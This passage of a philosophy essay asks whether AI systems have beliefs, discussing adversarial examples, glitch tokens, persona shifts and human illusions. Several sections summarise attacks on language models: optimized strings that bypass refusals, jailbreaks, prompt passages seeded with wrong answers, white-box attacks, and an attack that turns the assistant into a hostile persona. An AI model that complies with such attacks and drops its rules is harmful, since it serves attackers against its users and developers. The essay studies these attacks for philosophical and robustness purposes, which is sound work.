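Choice blindness is harder to explain, because a participant's false belief about which photograph she chose accounts for her not objecting to the swap, but not for why she might give reasons that fit only the face she rejected. Dennett holds that people are normally the best authority on their own beliefs, but we can't rely on that authority here. Her explanation conflicts with her choice, so we have to discount one of them. Though her explanation is a failed step, the rest of her behavior makes sense, because she believes she is holding the photograph she chose, has heard a reasonable question about it and wants to answer.

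Direct stimulation of the brain comes closest, among the human cases, to making someone unintelligible. A patient who wrongly reported having moved had a false percept, and her belief that she had moved explains the report. A patient who moved without realizing it is a harder case, because nothing she believed or wanted explains the movement, and the surgeon who applied the current could have predicted it without knowing anything about her mind. But if she denied having moved, that is what we would expect from someone who didn't know she had. A person can evidently make one unintelligible movement and remain intelligible in every other respect.

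Such a movement doesn't establish premise (4), because the current bypassed the senses. No belief explains a seizure caused by flashing lights either, but a seizure isn't a wrong answer. The optimized attacks on people have so far produced false perceptions and slight biases.

### Glitch tokens

Language models give us more behavior to interpret than image classifiers do, and some of their failures are strange. Researchers have used optimization to find apparently meaningless strings of text that, when added to a request, make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. The model's reply may be coherent, but the string's effect on it is unintelligible.

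Glitch tokens cause odder behavior, and we know much more about why. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model represents each token by a long row of numbers that it learns during training. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were examining these rows in OpenAI's GPT models when they noticed some peculiar tokens. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". Other glitch tokens led to insults or to the reply that the model couldn't hear.

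The cause was that developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different collection of text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token. If that string hardly ever occurs in the model's training text, the model has almost no chance to learn what the token stands for, and the token's row of numbers stays close to its arbitrary starting values. Sander Land and Max Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), call such tokens under-trained. They looked for tokens whose rows resembled those of tokens known to be unused, then checked these candidates by asking the model to repeat them. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models.

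"Distribute" would be a sensible answer if the model had misread the username as that word. We can test whether it did, because a model that had made this mistake should also define the username as "to give out", use it correctly in a sentence and spell it with a "d". If it did all this, the error would be a fairly ordinary false percept. But if the model gave one word when asked to repeat the string, an unrelated word when asked to spell it and an insult when asked what it meant, no single misreading would explain all three answers. Inventing a new belief for each answer, as we did for the lectern, would teach us nothing.

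The insults and the claims about hearing are the best candidates for a breakdown, because a model that wanted to be helpful and didn't recognize a word could have said so. Land and Bartolo's method also fits the definition closely. They could use the model's internal numbers to identify the tokens likely to cause trouble before seeing any of its answers. Someone who knew only what the model seemed to believe and want would not have known which username to try.

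Glitch tokens therefore give some support to premise (1), that AI systems behave unintelligibly under optimized attack, but Rumbelow and Watkins came across a gap in the model's training rather than optimizing a string to produce "distribute". The failure is also local, like the patient's unnoticed movement, because a model that can't repeat one username may handle the rest of the conversation normally.

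Models newer than GPT-3 can have such tokens too. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong listed many in DeepSeek-V3, released the month before. Making a model more capable doesn't by itself remove them, because they come from a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. Developers can avoid them by checking the vocabulary for unused tokens and either deleting those tokens or training the model on them.

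### The missing seahorse

In 2025, people noticed that several leading chatbots, when asked whether there was a seahorse emoji, answered that there was and tried to show it. Unicode, the standard that determines which emoji exist, has never included one. The chatbots produced a tropical fish or a horse, wrote that this was wrong, and tried another animal, sometimes continuing for many lines.

Many people also remember a seahorse emoji. The belief is reasonable, since there are emoji for a dolphin, an octopus and several kinds of fish. A model that learned from people's writing might have picked up the belief from them or made the same inference. So the first answer, that the emoji exists, is a mistake that people and models share, and it needs no more explanation in the model than in a person.

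Someone who misremembers the seahorse emoji will look for it on her phone, fail to find it and say that she could have sworn it was there. Unlike a model, she won't send a fish and then a horse while trying to send a seahorse. The programmer Theia Vogel examined the internal states of an openly available model and proposed that it combines something like "seahorse" and "emoji", much as it would for an emoji that exists. In this account, the model's last stage has to choose from a fixed list of tokens, and it picks something close because the list contains no seahorse emoji.

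Most of the spiral passes the test for a failed step, so we shouldn't call all of it a breakdown. If we suppose that the model believes there is a seahorse emoji and is trying to show it, we can explain why it makes an attempt, why it produces a sea creature or a horse rather than a teapot, and why it then rejects the fish. Those attributions don't explain the slip itself, but Vogel's account does. The repetition is harder to explain this way. After ten failures, a reasonable agent would begin to doubt that the emoji exists, and a model that never did would be a little like Otto, with all the information it needed and no sign of using it. Some of the models did eventually conclude that there was no such emoji.

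### Does an image classifier do enough to be unintelligible?

Most of the adversarial examples in this debate come from image classifiers. The network that labeled a panda a gibbon did nothing else that could show whether it believed the animal was a gibbon, such as checking for long arms or predicting that the animal would swing from a branch.

Dennett raises a similar problem about thermostats. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But if we connected the same device to different parts, it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we should say only that it believes something is too F, where F could be almost anything. To give it beliefs about heat, we would have to connect it to the world in more ways. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its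 own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives its states more functions and leaves fewer other things they could be about.

An image classifier's input is much richer than a thermostat's, but its output is about equally poor. The input ties the classifier closely to the look of things, since a network trained on photographs of animals couldn't run a water tank. The output is a position on a list, and if an engineer swapped the words "panda" and "gibbon" on that list, nothing inside the network would change. The label also leads to no further action, so we have little basis for attributing desires to the classifier, and Dennett stresses that we can only attribute beliefs and desires together. For example, a man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry.

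"It believes this is a gibbon" therefore adds very little to "it returned the label 'gibbon'". The attribution fails Bennett's unity condition, because there is only one kind of episode and nothing to unify. But it adds just as little when the picture is unaltered and the label is right, so the attack on the panda photograph didn't destroy an interpretation that had worked well. For a classifier, premise (1) may be true simply because there was so little to interpret, in which case the argument doesn't need the adversarial example.

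The objection is more interesting for systems that can answer follow-up questions. Suppose researchers perturbed a photograph of a panda until a vision-language model called the animal a gibbon, then asked the model how the animal moves, what it eats and which parts of the picture show its arms. If the model described a small ape that swings through trees and pointed to the panda's forelegs as its long arms, it would have made the same kind of mistake as the hiker. If it said "gibbon" but then described a black and white bear eating bamboo, one step would have failed, probably the one that finds the name. In a breakdown, the answers would have no connection with one another or with any animal, and they would change whenever someone reworded the question.

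## Must beliefs explain behavior under attack as well as ordinary behavior?

Suppose a system's ordinary behavior makes perfect sense if we treat it as having beliefs, but the system breaks down completely when someone shows it an optimized input. Premise (2) of the objection to machine beliefs implies that the system has no beliefs at all, even when nobody is attacking it. We can use the graded test of mistakes to classify one response as a breakdown, but not to decide how much that breakdown should count against the rest of the system's behavior.

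### Two arguments about the range of conditions

One can defend premise (2) by arguing that beliefs have to hold up wherever the believer might end up.

(6) A system has beliefs only if they would help explain its behavior in every possible circumstance, however rare.

(7) Optimized attacks are possible circumstances.

So whatever would behave unintelligibly under optimized attack has no beliefs.

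One can attack premise (2) by starting from what we use beliefs for.

(8) A system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough in the conditions it normally meets.

(9) Some systems are predictable in this way even though they would behave unintelligibly under optimized attack.

So premise (2) is false.

The argument from (8) and (9) has no premise about people. If it works, premise (2) is false whether or not an attack could make a person unintelligible, and the parity reply doesn't need premise (4).

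There is something right about (6), because we can learn more from one rare question than from many common ones. A student who has memorized the answers to every past exam will seem to understand chemistry until an examiner writes a new question. If she then fails, we don't excuse her on the grounds that new questions are rare.

But "every possible circumstance" is too strong. A woman under general anesthetic still believes that her car is parked outside the hospital, though nothing she does shows it. Someone defending (6) could count only circumstances that reach the system through its senses while it is awake. Then a person with photosensitive epilepsy would have no beliefs, even in a room where nothing flashes, because flashing lights could cause a seizure that no belief explains. The defender could also exclude inputs that stop the system from working properly, but a defender of machine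 beliefs could exclude the perturbed panda on the same grounds. To count the panda but not the seizure, (6) needs an independent account of working properly. One candidate is that the system still gives one of its usual answers. The network does this when it labels the panda "gibbon", but a person having a seizure doesn't.

Limiting the size of the perturbation doesn't make the range neutral either. If an attack counts only when people can't see the change, human eyesight sets the limit in a test that people are also supposed to take. The attacker's knowledge matters too. A fair version of (6) would give the attacker full access to both networks and brains, or to neither.

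The word "normally" in (8) causes just as much trouble. If it means "often", whether a system has beliefs depends on how often people try to fool it. People constantly try to fool a spam filter in use, but nobody attacks an identical program in a laboratory. If "normal" conditions are the ones that training or evolution prepared a system for, attacks are normal for a network trained to resist them and abnormal for an ordinary one, so the more resistant network would have to pass a harder test. If normal conditions are simply those in which the system makes sense, no system could ever fail the test.

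Both sides could make the test fair by agreeing, before they look at any results, on the range of conditions in which beliefs must explain behavior. They would describe that range without mentioning people or machines, and accept the result for both. They would still need a reason to choose one range over another.

### The same behavior with different weights

Here is an invented example. Two systems, A and B, would respond in exactly the same way to every input. For each of them, attributing beliefs and desires correctly predicts 95 percent of responses to ordinary inputs and 10 percent of responses to attack inputs. If w is the share of attacks among all inputs, then

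overall success = (1 − w) × 0.95 + w × 0.10

Attackers rarely bother with A, so attacks make up 0.01 percent of its inputs. They make up half of B's.

| System | Share of attacks | Calculation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.9999 × 0.95 + 0.0001 × 0.10 | 94.99% |
| B | 50% | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 | 52.5% |

If a believer has to be predictable at least 90 percent of the time, A has beliefs and B doesn't. Nothing inside the systems explains the difference. B would become a believer if the attacks on it stopped, and A would no longer be one if attacks made up more than about 5.9 percent of its inputs.

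Now suppose A is a person and B is a network. This case is even more artificial, since no experiment has shown that attacks make people so unpredictable. If we score the person on her daily life and the network on attacks in a laboratory, the result depends on how much weight we chose to give ordinary conditions and attacks for each. The same is true in reverse if we score the network on clean photographs and the person on a day with a skilled magician.

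We could do without weights by scoring each system only on its worst kind of input. A and B would then both score 10 percent and fail. This is close to what (6) requires, and it at least treats the two alike. But a system that failed on one strange picture in a billion would score no better than one that always failed, so the score would be a poor guide to which system it is useful to treat as a believer.

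The 90 percent threshold is also arbitrary. *AI Wellbeing* describes an alternative that interpretationists like Dennett use to avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers. On this standard, being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them only if attributing beliefs explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. Under attack, treating a network as an artifact will often explain it better, since an attacker with white-box access can calculate which label it will give. On ordinary inputs, attributing beliefs may still explain it better. So this standard avoids the arbitrary threshold, but we still have to choose the range of inputs to apply it to.

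*AI Wellbeing* also distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having beliefs, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions. Someone could add resistance to attack to these conditions, but premise (2) would then rest on the added condition, which would need its own argument.

Goldstein and Lederman ask only that an interpretation predict a system's actions "sufficiently well". Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, had put the view in terms of explaining behavior well. Neither wording specifies how many kinds of situation an interpretation must cover. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Goldstein and Lederman judge an interpretation by its accuracy, power and tractability, which roughly means that it should usually be right, tell us a lot, and be simple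 enough to use.

These criteria are more detailed than a single percentage. An interpreter who declines to make predictions about attack inputs keeps her accuracy but loses some power. If she invents a special belief for each attack, her interpretation becomes harder to use. On this approach, weakness to attack makes an interpretation worse but not worthless, so premise (2) looks too strong. Anyone defending it has to explain why losing power over a few inputs should mean that a system has no beliefs.

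### How well does one number predict a model's answers?

Premise (9) requires systems that are predictable in ordinary conditions. The most careful evidence that language models meet this requirement comes from Smolin and Wilder, who asked nine models their 16 questions about each case. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players in the party game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social science experiments in which the models had to judge which of two groups would score higher on average.

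Three of the questions asked for a likelihood, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was simply a choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 came in matched sets of three. In one set, for example, a model might have to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 10 percent, decide whether to take a bet that won 9 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point otherwise, and decide whether to screen if a missed illness was 9 times as bad as a needless test. Someone who only cares about the average result should switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three.

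From a model's answers to a case, Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden number z between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief, and linked it to each decision by

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and β > 0

The logit maps numbers between 0 and 1 onto a scale from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 0.5 at zero. Each question has its own α and β. The model is equally likely to output yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, and β determines how sharply it switches. An invented model with α = 2.2 and β = 1 switches at a belief of about 10 percent. It outputs yes about 32 percent of the time at a belief of 5 percent, and about 79 percent of the time at 30 percent. With α = 8.8 and β = 4, it still switches at about 10 percent, but those rates become about 5 percent and over 99 percent.

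The formula deliberately requires that a stronger belief always make "yes" more likely. With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any behavior, and we would learn nothing by calling it a belief. When Smolin and Wilder allowed curved relationships or a pair of hidden numbers, the predictions didn't noticeably improve.

They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, or did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers well and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in them. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, whose decisions rose only loosely with z, while the strongest models came close to switching at a fixed threshold.

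In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to kinds of question they had not used to fit the formula. They fitted it on two of the three framings, such as thresholds and bets, and predicted answers in the third. They did the same with domains, and then with an unseen framing in an unseen domain. For the best models, the predictions still ranked answers almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably.

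For the best models, the single stated probability also had more than 90 percent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder don't assume this is irrational, since a risk-averse person might do the same. They suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that don't work quite like probabilities.

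Even this study excluded some behavior. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could read all 16 of a model's answers in the requested format. That removed 37 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, about 19 percent for the small model Gemma 3 4B, and none for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models. A garbled answer might be a formatting slip or a sign of confusion, so the weaker models' scores may be slightly too high.

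None of the study's questions was an optimized attack, so the study supports only the part of (9) about ordinary conditions, at least for simple yes-or-no decisions. It does not show what the same models would do under attack.

The method could be extended to attacks, however. Suppose a model's answers about a patient fit a belief of 3 percent, and an attacker adds an optimized string to the patient's profile that raises the stated probability to 60 percent. The 12 matched decisions have thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent, so a model that really believed 60 percent should switch to yes on all of them. The attack would have given it a false belief, but that belief would still explain its answers. If only the stated number changed, the attack would have interfered with just one kind of answer. If the 16 answers no longer fitted any value of z, that would be better evidence of a breakdown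 than any single bizarre label.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Smolin and Wilder kept the facts of a case fixed and varied what the model had to do with them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which defines belief in terms of prediction, examines prompts that change the model's supposed situation. It uses these cases as evidence that context affects models' beliefs much more than those of people or animals.

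In one experiment, researchers at Google DeepMind told the company's model Gemini, in the standing instructions before a conversation, that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then kept answering as Qwen, and only strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) stopped it. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers also used prompts from an existing test of honesty, including one that cast the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. After these prompts, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini.

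The researchers infer that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed, while the secret agent prompt led it to play a role. That is plausible, though Gemini might also have taken "you are Qwen" as an order to keep using the name and "pretend" as permission to stop. The experiments tested only language models, so the comparison with people rests on familiar facts rather than measurement.

It is still hard to imagine one sentence changing an adult's mind about who she is. She has a body, a lifetime of memories and friends who know her, while Gemini has little evidence beyond its training and the text it is given. A patient who woke up with no memory might well believe the first nurse who told her a name. If a belief changes because the evidence changed, the change is intelligible, even if an attacker can easily cause it.

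Beliefs that change this easily make predictions less powerful, because what we learn in one conversation may not apply in the next. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results, because a model's answers can fit together closely within one context but stop fitting together when somebody changes the context.

The other problem that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises is about desires. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can guess that a hungry dog wants food, so we can infer from its behavior where it thinks the food is. We are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so we have to infer both its desires and its beliefs from its behavior. Smolin and Wilder partly avoided this problem because many of their prompts stated the payoffs.

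A chatbot also has few ways to act apart from talking. If a man says the ice is safe but won't step on it, we treat his refusal as better evidence of what he believes. A chatbot that contradicts itself gives us only conflicting statements. Systems that write software or use other tools provide more evidence, because what they do may conflict with what they say.

Suppose that a jailbroken model explains how to pick a lock after first refusing. It may have come to believe that the user is a locksmith, stopped caring about burglary, or decided that it is helping with a novel. Each interpretation makes sense of the answer, whereas premise (1) concerns behavior that no reasonable interpretation fits. Further questions might narrow down the interpretations, but being unable to choose between them is not evidence that the model lacks beliefs.

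### Who or what has the beliefs?

The sentence "The model believes it is Qwen" does not specify what has the belief. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates. The model is a fixed set of parameters used in huge numbers of conversations. A virtual instance is the model running in one conversation, whichever computers run it. A persona is a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that a model can adopt, drop and resume. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues through a conversation even if the company switches models partway.

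According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman hold that no set of beliefs and desires predicts a model's behavior well across all its conversations, but that instances are predictable. An instance tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it pursues whatever goals its prompt sets.

Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to counting instances separately. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. But answers from one instance still helped predict another's decisions, so instances of the same model seem to share much of what they believe.

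The choice changes what an attack disrupts. Suppose a company runs 5,000 conversations of equal length, and halfway through one of them an attacker turns the helpful assistant into a hostile character. The attacked half is 50 percent of that conversation and 0.01 percent of the total, so the two invented weights in the earlier example can describe a single event.

| What has the beliefs | What the attack does | How often the assistant's beliefs and desires predict its answers |
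|---|---|---|
| The model | Disturbs a tiny part of one believer's behavior | 94.99% |
| The virtual instance | Changes one believer's character halfway through | 52.5% |
| The persona within one conversation | Ends one believer and starts another | 95% for the assistant, which is gone after the attack |
| The persona across all conversations | Lets a different existing believer take over | 95% for the assistant, which continues elsewhere |

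The figure for the model assumes that one interpretation fits all 5,000 conversations, which Goldstein and Lederman would deny.

The virtual instance is the most promising choice for an objector, because the attack disrupts half of its behavior. On the persona views, the assistant's beliefs still explain the assistant's answers, and the hostile character may also be intelligible once we attribute different desires to it. Beckmann and Butlin describe an "evil" persona that models adopt after quite different kinds of narrow training, and that carefully written conversations can bring out without retraining.

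Interpreters could abuse this by inventing a new persona whenever a prediction fails. Goldstein and Lederman rule out dividing a system too finely, and Beckmann and Butlin look for boundaries inside the network. They cite work in which Lu and co-authors had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. In one model, four directions of variation accounted for 70 percent of the differences between roles, while in the other two it took 8 and 19. The main direction ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to characters such as ghosts and demons.

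In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They shifted the model's stored internal record of its earlier replies toward the assistant persona and left the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a "language model". This suggests that the persona depends on something inside the network that persists from reply to reply. They call the result preliminary, and there is still little evidence for sharp boundaries between personas.

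Their distinction between personas and shallower roles also helps with role play. An assistant that plays the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character doesn't. There isn't much reason to say that the beliefs or desires have changed except in the deeper case.

We have to be willing to apply the same division to people that we choose for machines. Phineas Gage was a responsible, well-liked railroad worker until an iron rod went through the front of his brain. Afterwards, people who had known him said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually count him as one person whose character changed. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a continuing body matters for people and not for language models. They also concede that a new persona can draw on the internal record the old one left behind, much as Gage kept his memories, which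 gives the virtual instance view some support.

The persona views account for breakdowns too conveniently. Beckmann and Butlin count something as a persona only if we can interpret it as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A burst of meaningless answers therefore belongs to no persona, and no persona can be unintelligible. If we treated people the same way, we could say that a man having a seizure isn't, for the moment, the person who has the beliefs. Premises (1) and (4) would then both be false by definition, and no experiment on machines or people could test either.

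## Do human weaknesses answer the objection to machine beliefs?

Premise (2) is that whatever behaves unintelligibly under optimized attack has no beliefs. The parity reply is that people would behave that way too (4) and people have beliefs (5), so (2) is false. But nobody has yet made a person behave unintelligibly by showing them an optimized input, so (4) remains unproven. Many people who doubt machine beliefs have a weaker premise in mind, perhaps that a system has no beliefs if attackers can fool it very often, or if it never notices its mistakes. Ordinary human weaknesses might be enough to answer these versions.

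### How much failure is too much?

Under the faintest attack in the 2023 experiments, people's choices matched the target 52 percent of the time, against 85.3 percent for a network. An objector can build this difference into the premise:

(2a) Whatever an attacker can fool more than k percent of the time has no beliefs.

If the threshold k is between the two figures, people have beliefs and the network doesn't. But the objector needs a reason for choosing k that doesn't depend on the scores. The score also depends on the trick. Participants in the choice blindness experiment missed 87 percent of the swapped photographs at the time, so a threshold high enough to count them as having beliefs would also count the network, at 85.3 percent. The objector could count only faint perturbations, but would then have to explain why those matter more to having beliefs than a card trick does.

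An attacker's success rate also doesn't measure how hard the victims are to understand. A perfect counterfeit banknote fools nearly every shopkeeper, but we can still understand the shopkeepers.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think few skeptics would say that any departure from human performance rules out a mental state, and that defenders of machine minds should grant that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors is strong evidence against one. The disputed systems fall between these extremes, making mistakes no person would make on some tasks and doing as well as people or better on others. For these systems, they put the skeptic's argument modestly, as the claim that a failure should lower our confidence that the model has the ability in question.

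This version needs no threshold. By Bayes' rule,

confidence after a failure = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here p is our confidence before the test that the system has beliefs, a is the chance that a system with beliefs would fail the test, and b is the chance that a system without beliefs would fail it. If p is 50 percent and b is 95 percent (both invented values), a failure lowers our confidence to about 10 percent when a is 10 percent, but only to about 46 percent when a is 80 percent.

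So human weaknesses matter even if (4) is false. People are our best sample of systems with beliefs, and the more often they fail a test, the less a machine's failure counts against its having beliefs. People resist faint perturbations well, which suggests that a is low, so the objection keeps some force. But this sample is narrow, because all people have much the same visual system, and their resistance may come from how primates see rather than from having beliefs.

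### Misled people and broken machines

Human and machine failures could also differ in kind. On the graded test of mistakes, optimized inputs have given people false perceptions and slight biases, while some machine failures look like breakdowns. If the objector uses "such ways" to mean only breakdowns, no attack has yet made a person fail in such ways.

Some breakdowns are milder than they first appear. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit on perception. They also discuss an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still gave this answer when someone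 changed the riddle so that the mother had died or the surgeon was male.

People make a similar mistake in the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer before the details are checked. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle.

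That still leaves stranger failures, such as the username that drew insults from a GPT-3 model. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) offers another way to think about them by distinguishing performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a small network learns to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network can develop a general method and still get new problems wrong because answers it memorized earlier interfere. Its performance improves once further training removes them.

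A sensible process can therefore produce a nonsensical output. But this defense doesn't depend on parity between humans and machines, since it would work just as well if people never failed. It is also easy to abuse, because we can always blame some interfering factor. The defense is convincing only if someone removes that factor and shows that performance returns.

Buckner (2021) reports in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that rotating, rescaling or smoothing a perturbed photograph disrupts many attacks, though nonsense pictures resist these countermeasures better. A network that recognizes the panda again after someone tilts the photograph has not lost the ability to recognize pandas. This makes the failure look more local, but the parity reply still lacks an example of a human breakdown.

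### Looking again

On one version of the objection, a state that never responds to further evidence isn't a belief. Someone who mistakes a stranger for a friend and waves will look again when she gets a blank stare, see her mistake and lower her hand, whereas an image classifier does no further processing after it gives its answer.

The objector is right that believers must be able to respond to evidence, but they don't have to see through every trick. Participants in the choice blindness experiment failed to report about three quarters of the swaps, even in interviews afterwards. Doubting one's own eyes also requires distinguishing how things look from how they are, which Buckner notes is difficult for children and adult chimpanzees. A child who hasn't mastered this distinction can still believe that her cup is on the table. The ability to correct one's own illusions is therefore better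 seen as a safeguard for beliefs than as a requirement for having them.

The objection also compares people who can look again with models that can't. The volunteers who saw the spider for 63 milliseconds couldn't look again either. A person with time to think is more like a model that reasons before answering.

Extra processing can correct a model's first answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe a language model that can repeat an internal processing step many times before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favored "jars", but after more it favored "glow sticks".

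The main evidence on deliberate attacks comes from Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how much reasoning OpenAI's o1 models wrote out before answering. In one attack, a passage of the prompt that the model was supposed to ignore contained many arithmetic problems with wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. The attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. In some versions it rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to pick up the attacker's pattern.

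People trying to make a model break its rules needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed.

The researchers also used photographs that others had perturbed to fool Google's chatbot Bard, with changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value. A version of o1 that accepts images classified more of them correctly when it reasoned longer. However, it also improved on the unperturbed originals, so the gain may not be specific to the attack. Like most tests on people, this was a test of transfer, because the images were made to fool a different system.

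An attacker with white-box access did better. Zaremba and colleagues replaced words in the prompt with rows of numbers that they could optimize directly. More reasoning still helped the model resist the attack on nearly all tasks, but the attack almost always succeeded with enough unrestricted rows. Reasoning gave little protection against reworded requests for harmful information, where it was often unclear whether an answer would break the rules.

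Two later papers narrow the result. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller, openly available models, but when attackers had access to the reasoning, more reasoning made the models easier to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which includes white-box attacks on images, reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. The proposed explanation is that reasoning works better the more the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data.

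If that is right, a model can overcome an attack by reasoning only when the picture has reached it in a usable form. People have an advantage because they can move their heads to get a new view. Reasoning longer about the same input doesn't give a model a new view, though tools to crop or enlarge the picture can.

In Watanabe's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, could usually distinguish how long a line looked from how long it was, though it may have learned to do so from text. Smolin and Wilder found that the beliefs they inferred changed as models reasoned, but such changes can make beliefs less accurate as well as more accurate. The objection that machines never correct themselves therefore applies to simple classifiers but is too broad for models that reason.

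### Can an imagined attack count?

Premise (4) is about what optimized attacks would do to people, and the most powerful of these attacks are hypothetical. Attacks on a monkey's neurons became stronger as the researchers' model of the neurons improved, but nobody has used this method to make an animal behave unintelligibly. An objector can fairly complain that a hypothetical weakness in humans doesn't excuse an actual weakness in machines.

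Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what kind of claim (2) is. If it is a claim about what having a belief requires, an imagined case can refute it. Suppose researchers found a sequence of colored dots that made your friend call every animal a gibbon for the next minute, and no belief or desire explained her answers. Hardly anyone would infer that she had never believed that Paris is in France. This judgment doesn't depend on whether such a sequence exists. The reply can therefore replace (4) with a weaker premise:

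(4a) Someone with beliefs could behave in such ways under optimized attack.

But (2) might instead mean only that systems that fail this way usually lack beliefs. Imagined cases don't affect a rule of thumb like this, and the experiments on real people then count in the objector's favor. However, a rule of thumb supports only the weaker conclusion that AI systems probably lack beliefs, and other evidence could outweigh it.

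An objector may add that we are confident the friend has beliefs only because of everything else we know about her.

### Reasons that don't depend on prediction

We have several reasons to think other people have beliefs besides our success in predicting them. Each of us knows that we have beliefs ourselves, other people have brains like ours, and they tell us what they think. With a machine, our evidence is mostly its behavior, so the same failure should weaken the case for machine beliefs more than the case for human beliefs.

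The formula for updating our confidence shows that this isn't a double standard. We assumed earlier that believers fail the test 10 percent of the time and other systems fail it 95 percent of the time. If we start out 99.9 percent sure that a person has beliefs, a failure still leaves us about 99 percent sure. If we start out 50 percent sure that a machine has beliefs, a failure leaves us about 10 percent sure.

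However, an objector who argues this way has given up (2) as a requirement. If a person could behave unintelligibly under attack and still have beliefs, then being intelligible under attack isn't necessary for having them. The attack is now one piece of evidence among others, and the conclusion depends largely on how confident the objector already was that the person or machine has beliefs.

That starting confidence is open to dispute. Our own case is a single example, and we know it less well than we think. Buckner cites patients in whom surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. If experimenters showed only the right half an instruction to walk, the patient would get up. The left half, which mostly controls speech, had never seen the instruction, so when asked why he got up, the patient might answer that he wanted a Coke. Such cases cast doubt on our knowledge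 of why we act, but they hardly show that we have no beliefs.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that biological features such as skin or a circulatory system seem irrelevant in principle to having a mind. They quote Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen pal. If we didn't need to see the pen pal to conclude that he had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view just because he turned out to be a machine.

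What a model says is weaker evidence of belief than what a person says, because models learned to imitate what people write. But we can't tell from this training alone what they learned. Grzankowski and colleagues note that predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be an exercise in logic.

How much these grounds matter depends on one's theory of belief. For an interpretationist, a familiar brain is only a sign that attributing beliefs will make sense of what a person does, and can't itself make the person a believer. People and machines then have to pass the same test under the same range of conditions, and human failures count as much as machine failures. The parity reply is therefore most useful against an interpretationist who requires success under attack, who would have to be ready to doubt human beliefs too.

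Realists about inner representations, or representationalists, count certain internal states as beliefs, and for them shared biology is good evidence that other people have such states. An attack on a person or a network might only keep such a state from affecting the answer, so a realist would want to know whether something inside the network still represents the panda after the attack. Millière and Rathkopf consider examining a network's internals the most direct way to find out whether an interfering factor caused a failure. They also warn that researchers can sometimes detect a feature that contributes little to what the network does, and a realist shouldn't call such a feature a belief.

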